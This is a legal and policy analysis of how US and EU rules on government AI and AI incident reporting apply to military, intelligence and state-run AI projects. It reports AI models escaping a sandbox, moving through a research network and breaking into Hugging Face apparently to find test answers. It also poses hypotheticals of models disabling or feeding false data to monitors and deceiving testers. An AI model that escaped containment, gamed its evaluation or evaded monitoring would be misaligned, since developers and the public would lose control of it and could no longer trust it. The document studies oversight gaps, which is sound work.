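M-25-21 also has an exclusion for research that could help a state-run project. It leaves out AI used for basic or applied research, unless the purpose is to develop particular applications for an agency. A laboratory training a general-purpose model could argue that it had no particular application in mind.

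The other exclusion is in a footnote. The statutory definition of "agency" omits government-owned, contractor-operated facilities, including national defense research laboratories such as Lawrence Livermore. But Vought's memorandum also covers AI developed "on behalf of" an agency, and the Energy Department is an agency. The laboratory would probably be exempt from duties addressed to agencies, such as appointing a chief AI officer. A model it built for the department to use would probably still be covered, unless it were part of a national security system.

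Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* reports that both OMB memoranda exempt national security systems, so their purchasing rules do not apply to those systems. One of these rules, described in Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, bars vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data unless the agency explicitly agrees. A military agency that wants the same protection for a classified system has to put it in the contract.

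### The public inventories

Congress requires most agencies to list their uses of AI every year. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave them until December 22, 2025, to submit their lists to the office and until January 28, 2026, to publish them. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit a list. Other agencies may leave out only AI in national security systems, AI within the intelligence community, and most research.

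The lists must include AI still in development, whether the agency or a contractor is building it. An unclassified Energy Department project could therefore be listed before its model was finished. The research exclusion would end once the department had an approved agreement to move the model into its operations.

An agency may leave an AI use off the public list if the Freedom of Information Act would let it withhold the information. It must still publish whatever details it can, and it may not withhold an entry to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment. Even when it withholds an entry, it must publish how many safety requirements it has waived for that use. Agencies publish no such count for national security systems.

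The inventory form has fields for whether an agency has tested a high-impact system, whether it monitors the system and whether the system has a fail-safe, but no field for accidents. An outsider could learn from the form that a system existed and whom to ask about it, but could not learn this much about an excluded system.

### The 2024 rules for the excluded side

Vought noted that "other policy" governs AI in national security systems, citing the Defense Department's responsible-AI strategy and autonomous-weapons directive, and the intelligence agencies' ethics principles. From October 2024 to June 2026, the main presidential policy was President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which required the Energy Department to develop rapid tests of AI models for nuclear risks.

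A framework published with NSM-25 prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing their risks, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, campaigns for privacy and tighter regulation of government AI. The framework gave national-security systems, which are excluded from the civilian rules, their own version of those rules and added a list of forbidden uses, which M-25-21 doesn't have.

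The White House's public text of Biden's NSM-25 refers to a classified annex on further sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

### What NSPM-11 requires

President Trump replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026, three days after signing Executive Order 14409 on the classified testing of private models. The new policy is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It applies to the Defense Department (the "Department of War" in the memorandum), the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role, such as the Energy Department.

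Under NSPM-11, agencies are mostly expected to adapt commercial or open-source AI, but they may develop AI themselves where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. The memorandum also orders a plan for high-security computing facilities to run "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". A state-run project would fit within this policy, so it would need no new presidential decision on AI governance.

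NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and steerability as the ability to shape its internal behavior toward given objectives. These goals are sensible, but the public text sets no minimum test score, doesn't require an outside evaluator and names nobody who could stop a deployment after a failed test. Officials had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels". They had the same deadline for a joint strategy on managing AI risks.

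NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible, through the chain of command, for ensuring that AI does not censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls these some of the clearest civil-liberties commitments in any US policy on AI, but notes that NSPM-11 creates no dedicated body or reporting requirement to enforce them. A private person cannot enforce NSPM-11 in court either.

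NSPM-11 leaves much of the detail to later documents. A classified annex and a policy on governing AI in national security systems were both due by September 3, 2026. The Committee on National Security Systems (an interagency body) and OMB's director had to write the policy and include "implementation and reporting requirements". The policy should match M-25-21 as far as "appropriate". The public text doesn't specify what agencies would have to report or to whom.

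NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analyzing, fixing and recovering from degraded performance or lost data, including technical malfunctions and attacks. The phrase appears nowhere else in the memorandum. It may be meant for the classified annex or the governance policy, or be left over from an earlier version. The definition covers "spillage", the usual term for classified data reaching a system not approved to hold it, so a model that copied itself out of a secure network would probably count. A model that deceived its testers while doing its job well would be harder to fit under the definition. The definition doesn't include a step for notifying anyone.

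### How much NSPM-11 changed

EPIC's main complaint is that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect rights but, unlike the 2024 framework, gives them no concrete steps for doing so. That is true of the public text. The governance policy could restore some of those steps by matching M-25-21, which also requires testing and monitoring of high-impact AI. But matching M-25-21 would not restore the 2024 framework's bans on certain uses, and if the policy included M-25-21's exemption for intelligence agencies, some of the most secretive users of AI would have no binding practices to follow.

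EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections cover noncitizens in the United States too. The wording can't remove those protections, but an official who relied on it might overlook them.

Commentators disagree about whether the new policy is more or less cautious than earlier ones. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, points to the testing requirements and the ban on unlawful surveillance as restraints missing from Trump's earlier directives. Small Wars Journal describes a shift from cautious governance to speed, and says NSPM-11 discards several layers of review before deployment. Both can be right, because Klare compares the new policy with Trump's 2025 policies and Small Wars Journal compares it with Biden's.

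Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assess NSPM-11 separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, finds more continuity than change in its substance and approves of its emphasis on human responsibility, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the policy requires both speed and safeguards.

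Nguyen also contrasts Biden's reliance on a civilian standards body to test frontier models with Trump's decision to move testing into the national security agencies. This slightly overstates the difference, because the Commerce Department was still signing agreements to test companies' models in May 2026. The change would still matter for a state-run project, because the organizations running the AI would also design the tests and could classify the results.

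NSPM-11 has supporters outside the government. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the updated military policies and the plans to recruit more technical experts. The White House argues in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. It wants soldiers and intelligence officers to get the best commercial models quickly. In May 2026, the Pentagon agreed with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks.

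### Autonomous weapons

M-25-21 names the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, as one of the policies that apply to the AI it excludes. The directive requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. NSPM-11 required the defense secretary to update the directive by September 3, 2026, and review it every year after that. The update must respect the chain of command, but NSPM-11 doesn't specify how much human judgment the new version has to preserve.

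Horowitz thinks an update makes sense because the technology has changed so fast, and points out that officials wrote the directive for internal use and could make it easier for the public to understand. Three days after Trump signed the memorandum, Small Wars Journal suggested that the new version might relax the requirements for nonlethal or lower-risk systems while keeping a human in the loop for lethal ones.

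Even a strict weapons directive would do little about laboratory accidents, because it would apply to a state-run project's model only if the military built the model into a weapon. It would not cover a planning or research model that escaped from a test network.

### Vendors that find a dangerous fault

NSPM-11's most contested rule concerns AI suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's "knowledge and approval".

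The rule followed a dispute with Anthropic. According to Nguyen, the company refused to drop contract terms barring its model's use in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld that designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

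NSPM-11's rule is about a vendor's power to switch its product off. A vendor can limit how customers may use a product without having that power. The government has good reasons to worry about it. A vendor that disabled a system in the middle of an operation could get soldiers killed, and an adversary that broke into the vendor's network could use the vendor's controls to disable the system too.

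But the rule would also make it harder to deal with a fault. Suppose a company's engineers discover in their own laboratory that a model they have supplied to the military can hide harmful actions from its monitoring software. They could withdraw the model from ordinary customers within hours, or send them a repaired version, but they would need approval before changing the military's model. NSPM-11 makes no exception for emergencies and sets no deadline for officials to reply. It neither forbids nor requires the company to warn officials, and it doesn't require them to act on a warning.

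The wording leaves unclear whether the company could turn the model off even with permission. Read strictly, the phrase about approval applies only to modifying a system, so the company must not have any means of disabling one. The White House fact sheet instead describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval", which would let the company keep an off switch and ask before using it. Under the strict reading, only the military could shut the model down, which might be a problem if its operators did not understand the fault. Nguyen describes the government as dependent on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

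Under NSPM-11, a vendor that acted without first getting approval would not automatically lose its government contracts. Agencies must terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern" of violating its policies, so a single emergency shutdown probably wouldn't require termination. Agency heads can also grant waivers of up to a year, which they must report to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Klare reads the termination clause as requiring agencies to end any AI program on which a company has placed unauthorized conditions, which goes further than the text. An individual contract could still penalize a first violation.

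The company would normally be free to tell its other customers about the fault, but officials could classify the fact that a deployed military system had it too. In a consortium-run project, the people who understood the model best might be unable to stop it or tell outsiders that it needed stopping. A laboratory that the government owned and staffed would avoid the problem of permission because it would have no vendor.

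### Whether a superintelligence ban would bind the government

Congress could override all these memoranda by passing a law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would permanently ban AI that outperforms humans across a broad range of tasks or could disempower humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules.

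*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. It mentions neither an exemption for federal agencies nor a duty on them. US courts normally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), holding that a federal agency could not use a procedure that allows any "person" to challenge a patent. "Entity" is broader and might include an agency, but a court would look for clearer signs of what Congress wanted.

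Most of the evidence suggests that the sponsors had companies in mind. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs", and the AI escapes it cites all happened at companies. In one, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), firms would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it. Stan describes charters for companies that build or sell it. The penalties are a "corporate death penalty" for entities, which would not make sense for a government body such as the Navy, and up to 20 years in prison for people, which could in principle apply to an official.

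However, the sponsors want to prevent superintelligence from being developed "anywhere in the world", and an exemption for the Pentagon would undermine that aim. The new department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their existence. If that included government systems, its staff could learn of an accident at a defense laboratory.

The bill's ban on "precursor" traits would make it hard to avoid the question of whether the bill binds the government. According to Roll Call, these traits include the ability to help design nuclear weapons, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions. An AI system built to help Livermore's scientists design warheads would have the first trait. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. If so, a ban that clearly bound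 the government could stop existing military work on the day it took effect, and the Pentagon would press Congress for an exemption.

As the sponsors summarize it, the bill would most clearly restrict a state-run project that depended on private companies. A contractor or a consortium of AI companies is plainly an "entity", and working for the government would not obviously exempt it. The same is probably true of a private operator of a government-owned laboratory. A Navy laboratory with its own staff would have the best argument that the ban did not apply to it.

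## Whether AI incident-reporting laws reach military and intelligence work

The EU and three US states have laws that require AI developers to report certain accidents to a government office. None would reliably cover a state-run AI project, because they make exceptions for military or federal work and mostly define an incident by the harm it causes. Under that definition, a model could escape from a laboratory without anyone having to report it, even at an ordinary company.

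### The EU's two reporting duties

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those for policing or hiring. The provider must report a "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority, a type of product-safety regulator, in the member state where it happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between its system and the harm, and normally no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

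Article 73 has little practical effect yet, because the main high-risk rules don't start until December 2027.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, and to national authorities where appropriate. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to report.

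The Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm here too, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a more detailed voluntary code of practice. Signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and the code counts a model copying its own weights to outside computers as such a breach. A signatory might therefore have to report an escape that injured nobody, if the model broke into someone else's computers in the process.

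The Act doesn't require authorities to publish incident reports, and it tells them to protect trade secrets and national security when they handle the information. EU law also doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

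The EU AI Act's incident-reporting rule, Article 73, leaves a wide gap for national security. Article 2(3) excludes purely military and national-security systems from the Act, and probably also models built solely for a member state's armed forces. Article 73 also covers only systems that a provider has placed on the EU market, so a defense ministry that built a system for itself might have no duty to report incidents under it even if lawmakers repealed the exclusion.

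### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the reporting duty to any "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

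Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents.

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

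A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

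SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion affects only incidents that involve harm from a catastrophic risk or deception that increases one. Injuries caused by stolen weights or a loss of control still count as incidents, because those categories don't mention catastrophic risk. If a model escaped from a federal project and injured someone, the project would therefore need another reason not to report it.

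The exclusion is also vague about whose activity it covers and what has to be lawful. When a company tests a model for the Pentagon at the company's own offices, it could argue that it is carrying out federal activity, while California could answer that the statute names the government and not its contractors. Running the test would be lawful, but the model's break-in to a stranger's network might not be.

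Even if a developer reports an accident, the public may learn almost nothing about it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, omitting anything that would compromise national security. The office or the state attorney general may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government.

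Enforcement is also limited. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but only from a developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A smaller company has the same duty to report but faces no penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't. A government laboratory has no revenue in the usual sense, so it might not meet the threshold either.

### An escape that California did not require anyone to report

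In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models were in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently because they inferred that it might be storing the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

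Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators voluntarily made the details public. OpenAI also notified EU authorities, according to GovAI.

The models, as KQED describes them, exploited software flaws and stolen credentials, which is different from deceiving OpenAI. That explains the result better than KQED's own account, which is that SB 53 covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running. Both claims are too broad. The law's deception category doesn't require any harm, and it excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking. If the models had also sent OpenAI false monitoring data, California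 would have had a much stronger case for requiring a report.

The legislature chose to narrow the law. A July 2025 draft would have required companies to report intrusions in which someone stole or altered a model's core code and created a safety risk, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*. A small late change limited the requirement to intrusions that hurt someone. This spares companies from reporting every minor security breach, but the state learns of some dangerous failures only after someone is hurt.

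GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing laws such as SB 53, likewise think California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September after several incidents of AI systems going rogue. In November the state announced next steps toward mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Neither step changes SB 53's definition of an incident, which only the legislature can amend.

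### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to revise it, and she signed the revisions on March 27, 2026. The revisions align the act with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

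New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law mainly in its reporting deadline. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules and enforce the act. Each report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. California requires the same four things. The New York attorney general can also enforce the act, but private citizens can't sue under it.

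Because the act is aligned with California's law, it probably has the same gaps. An escape that injured nobody would usually not count as an incident, lawful federal activity would not count as a catastrophic risk, and the public would see little of what developers reported. The Department of Financial Services could clarify the definitions by regulation, but it could not create a duty that the act doesn't contain. Illinois has also enacted an incident-reporting requirement for frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

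### Why a state can't simply order a federal laboratory to report

Even if California amended SB 53 to cover every escape and deleted the exclusion for federal activity, the Constitution would still be an obstacle. It makes federal law supreme over state law, and since *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819 the Supreme Court has taken this to mean that states can't tax or regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress agrees.

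The rule applies even to modest requirements. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court held that a state could not punish a postal employee for driving a mail truck without a state license. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), it held that Kentucky could not make federal facilities obtain air-pollution permits. Congress had told those facilities to comply with state pollution requirements but had not clearly told them to get permits.

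Congress responded in 1977 by amending the Clean Air Act to make federal facilities follow state procedures too, expressly including reporting requirements. Congress hasn't done the same for AI accidents, though it could with a sentence or two.

Private contractors get narrower protection. A state can generally regulate them as long as its law doesn't regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against the government or the companies it deals with. The Supreme Court restated this rule in *United States v. Washington* (2022), when it struck down a workers' compensation law that applied only to certain federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site.

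The most useful precedent for incident reporting is *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), in which the Supreme Court upheld state rules requiring companies that sold alcohol to military bases in the state to file monthly reports and label the bottles. SB 53 similarly regulates private suppliers, and applies to frontier developers whether or not they have federal customers. California therefore has a good argument that it can require reports from an AI company that does Pentagon work in its own data center. The company could answer that a report about a secret weapons program interferes with federal operations far more than a report on alcohol sales does.

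A contractor that runs a federal laboratory has a stronger claim to immunity from state law. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), which concerned a privately operated, government-owned uranium plant in Ohio, the Supreme Court said that a federal facility performing a federal function is shielded from direct state regulation even when a contractor runs it. Ohio won only because Congress had clearly authorized the state law. Lawrence Livermore, in California, is also government-owned and run by a contractor. Its operator would probably be immune from SB 53's reporting duty for work at the laboratory, while an AI company doing similar work at its own offices might not be.

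### Preemption and the Obernolte-Trahan bill

Congress can also override, or preempt, state laws that regulate private companies. No federal statute currently preempts the state reporting duties as a whole, although federal secrecy law can override them in particular cases.

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can lead to lawsuits, but a president can't repeal a state statute by order. Congress had already turned down a broader approach in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

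In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

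On July 23 the sponsors introduced a more focused bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The bill would create a federal reporting duty broader than California's. Loss of control of a frontier model would count as an incident even if nobody was injured, and so would any theft or unauthorized change of its weights. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The report would go to a new under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

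The bill copies SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity, again as part of the definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion would matter less, though, because companies would have to report a loss of control or a theft of weights even if it posed no catastrophic risk. An AI company that lost control of a model while working for the Pentagon would therefore have to tell the Commerce Department. It could not avoid reporting by claiming immunity from state regulation, because the bill would be a federal law.

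The bill might still not cover a laboratory that the government staffed with its own employees. The reporting duty applies to an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and courts would hesitate to read that as including a federal body such as the Navy, especially in a bill that enforces its duties with fines. The model must also be "made available or used" in commerce, and one that had never left a classified network might not meet that requirement.

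In return for the federal duty, states would lose the power to enforce their own. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. The bill's wording is less clear. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers, and California could argue that a duty dating from January 2026 isn't new. Unlike the June draft, the bill has no three-year limit on preemption.

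A developer might also have nobody to report to for up to six months. Preemption would start as soon as the bill became law, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its reporting system.

The bill would tell the public little about AI incidents. The press release announcing it, Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), quotes Representative Erin Houchin calling that week's escape of an AI system from its testing environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But developers would submit their reports confidentially, and from 2028 the under secretary would send Congress and the president an annual summary without names or details that could compromise national security.

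### One escape in four places

Suppose engineers are testing how well a frontier model finds software flaws. The model switches off the program that monitors it and reaches an outside company's network before the engineers shut it down. It doesn't copy any of its weights, damage anything or injure anyone. Whether anyone must report this depends on where it happens.

The table gives the result for a US national laboratory such as Livermore, a US company working under a classified contract, a US company whose commercial model the military also uses, and a European defense ministry. "Definition fails" means the event does not count as an incident, so the developer doesn't need an exemption. Any further obstacle is listed after that phrase.

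| Where it happens | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national laboratory | **Definition fails**; model not on EU market | **Definition fails**; model not on EU market | **Definition fails**; federal immunity | Incident counts, but unclear whether the laboratory is covered |
| US company, classified contract | **Definition fails**; model not on EU market | **Definition fails**; model not on EU market | **Definition fails**; contract may override the duty | Report probably due within 72 hours |
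| US company, commercial model | **Definition fails** | **Definition probably fails**, but code of practice may call for a report within five days | **Definition fails** | Report due within 72 hours |
| European defense ministry | **Definition fails**; military exclusion | **Definition fails**; probably excluded | **Definition fails**; beyond the states' reach | Incident counts, but the ministry is not covered |

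The deception category in the state laws comes closest to covering the escape, but switching off a monitoring program in plain view is not deception. If the model had instead fed the program false data to make everything look normal, the event might have qualified, but only if it also showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Companies and regulators could easily disagree about whether it did, since the laws don't define how much greater the risk has to be.

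An incident involving the commercial model might be reportable in Europe because the company already sells the model there. Reaching another company's network without permission could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code of practice, though a brief connection that exposed no data might not. The code binds only companies that signed it. A company that didn't sign could argue that the incident didn't meet the Act's own definition.

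If the escape injures someone, exemptions determine whether the law requires a report. Suppose the model disrupts equipment at a hospital and a patient is hurt. The company with the commercial model would have to report to California within 15 days, and to New York within 72 hours once the RAISE Act is in force. The company with the classified contract would have the same duties unless federal law or its contract overrode them. The national laboratory could rely on federal immunity, and the European ministry on the military exclusion. In those two cases the injury would not change what the law required, and any report would have to go through other channels, such as Congress or an inspector general.

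The commercial company could also have to report an accident at a military site. SB 53 covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of the developer's frontier models, and doesn't require the developer to have been running the model. If soldiers lost control of the model and someone was injured, the company's duty to report would begin when it discovered the incident, but the military might never tell the company about it.

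### When a company must both report and keep the secret

Suppose SB 53 requires a company with a classified contract to report that a model seriously deceived its engineers, but federal officials have classified the details. If the company can't obey both SB 53 and federal secrecy law, federal law prevails. By its own terms, SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal body.

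However, SB 53 stops applying only to the extent of the conflict. If officials have classified the technical explanation but not the fact that the incident happened, the company could still tell California the date and that a model in internal use had deceived its developer, without explaining how. If they have classified the existence of the test, the company probably can't report anything.

Some state emergency officials have federal security clearances, but to receive the full report they would also need a federal finding that they had a need to know, and an approved system for storing classified material. California's SB 53 tells the Office of Emergency Services to limit some reports to staff with a "specific need to know", but this state safeguard doesn't authorize anyone to receive federal secrets.

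The exception for contracts can also protect unclassified information. A long-standing Defense Department clause forbids contractors to release even unclassified information about their work without a contracting officer's written approval. If the officer approved a report to California, there would be no conflict and the company would have to send it, but after a refusal the company could claim that the contract exempted it from reporting. California could object that a general confidentiality clause does not strictly conflict with a confidential report to a regulator, but the meaning of a strict conflict is untested. As written, the exception may let a federal official decide case by case whether a state law applies.

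The penalties also give companies a reason not to report. A company that wrongly withholds a report risks a civil fine of up to $1 million in California, but employees who wrongly disclose classified information risk prison, and their company could lose its access to classified work. A cautious lawyer with 15 days to decide in California, or 72 hours in New York, would usually advise against reporting until federal officials gave permission.

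If a company sells the same model to the military and the public, its engineers may learn of a dangerous flaw only through classified work, which they can't describe. They could try to reproduce the flaw in the commercial version, using only unclassified information, and then warn customers. But if the flaw is deceptive behavior, deliberately trying to reproduce it would be a test designed to elicit it, and SB 53 excludes such tests from its reporting requirement. The company might then have good evidence of a dangerous flaw in a public product and no duty to tell the state, though it could report voluntarily if officials agreed that the new evidence was unclassified.

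The conflict could be sharper between the United States and the EU. An American company that sells a frontier model in Europe must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the AI Act makes no exception for information that a foreign government has classified. If a military customer's accident revealed that the commercial model had caused serious harm, the company might have to choose between risking a large European fine and committing a crime under US law. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests, but neither the company nor the Pentagon could invoke that right.

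The FRONTIER Act would make the US conflict easier to resolve, because the Commerce Department can employ officials with clearances and receive classified reports. The bill doesn't provide a procedure for receiving them, though the under secretary could create one by regulation. A developer that releases a model under confidentiality obligations for national security reasons could delay publishing its safety report, as long as it sent the report to the under secretary first. The bill has no similar rule for accidents. State attorneys general who had opted in to receive incident reports could not lawfully read the classified ones without federal permission.

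A contract could prevent much of the trouble by listing in advance the unclassified facts that a company may report after an accident. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on AI in national security systems, doesn't require such a term. Federal officials have little reason to offer one under SB 53, because they may be able to block a report by leaving the ordinary confidentiality clause in place.

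## Who could still learn of an accident in a classified AI program

Even if no incident-reporting law covers a defense laboratory, people outside the program can still learn of an accident there. Some members of Congress, inspectors and security officials are entitled to certain information, though most of them are not allowed to pass it on. Outsiders can request records or sue, but judges usually defer to officials about what must stay secret.

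### Congress

The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires agencies involved in intelligence to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including any "significant intelligence failure". They must report such a failure in writing, with the facts and an explanation of why it matters. The statute sets no deadline in days.

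The NSA would probably have to tell the intelligence committees about a serious loss of control over a model it was using to break codes. The loss might not count as an "intelligence failure", a term the statute doesn't define and people mostly use for missed warnings, but the NSA also has a general duty to report on intelligence activities. That duty would not cover an Energy Department project to train a model for scientific research, or a Navy project to steer ships, however secret they were. The armed services, energy and appropriations committees would have to rely mainly on their power to ask questions and withhold money, and they might not know there was anything to ask about.

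Even intelligence agencies can hold some information back, because they must inform the committees only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods or other exceptionally sensitive matters. A neighboring provision prevents officials from citing the statute itself as authority for refusing the committees information on the ground that it is classified, but the "due regard" clause still lets them argue about timing and detail. PolicyRisk's *War and National Defense* slightly overstates this provision by summarizing it as forbidding anyone to refuse the committees information because it is classified.

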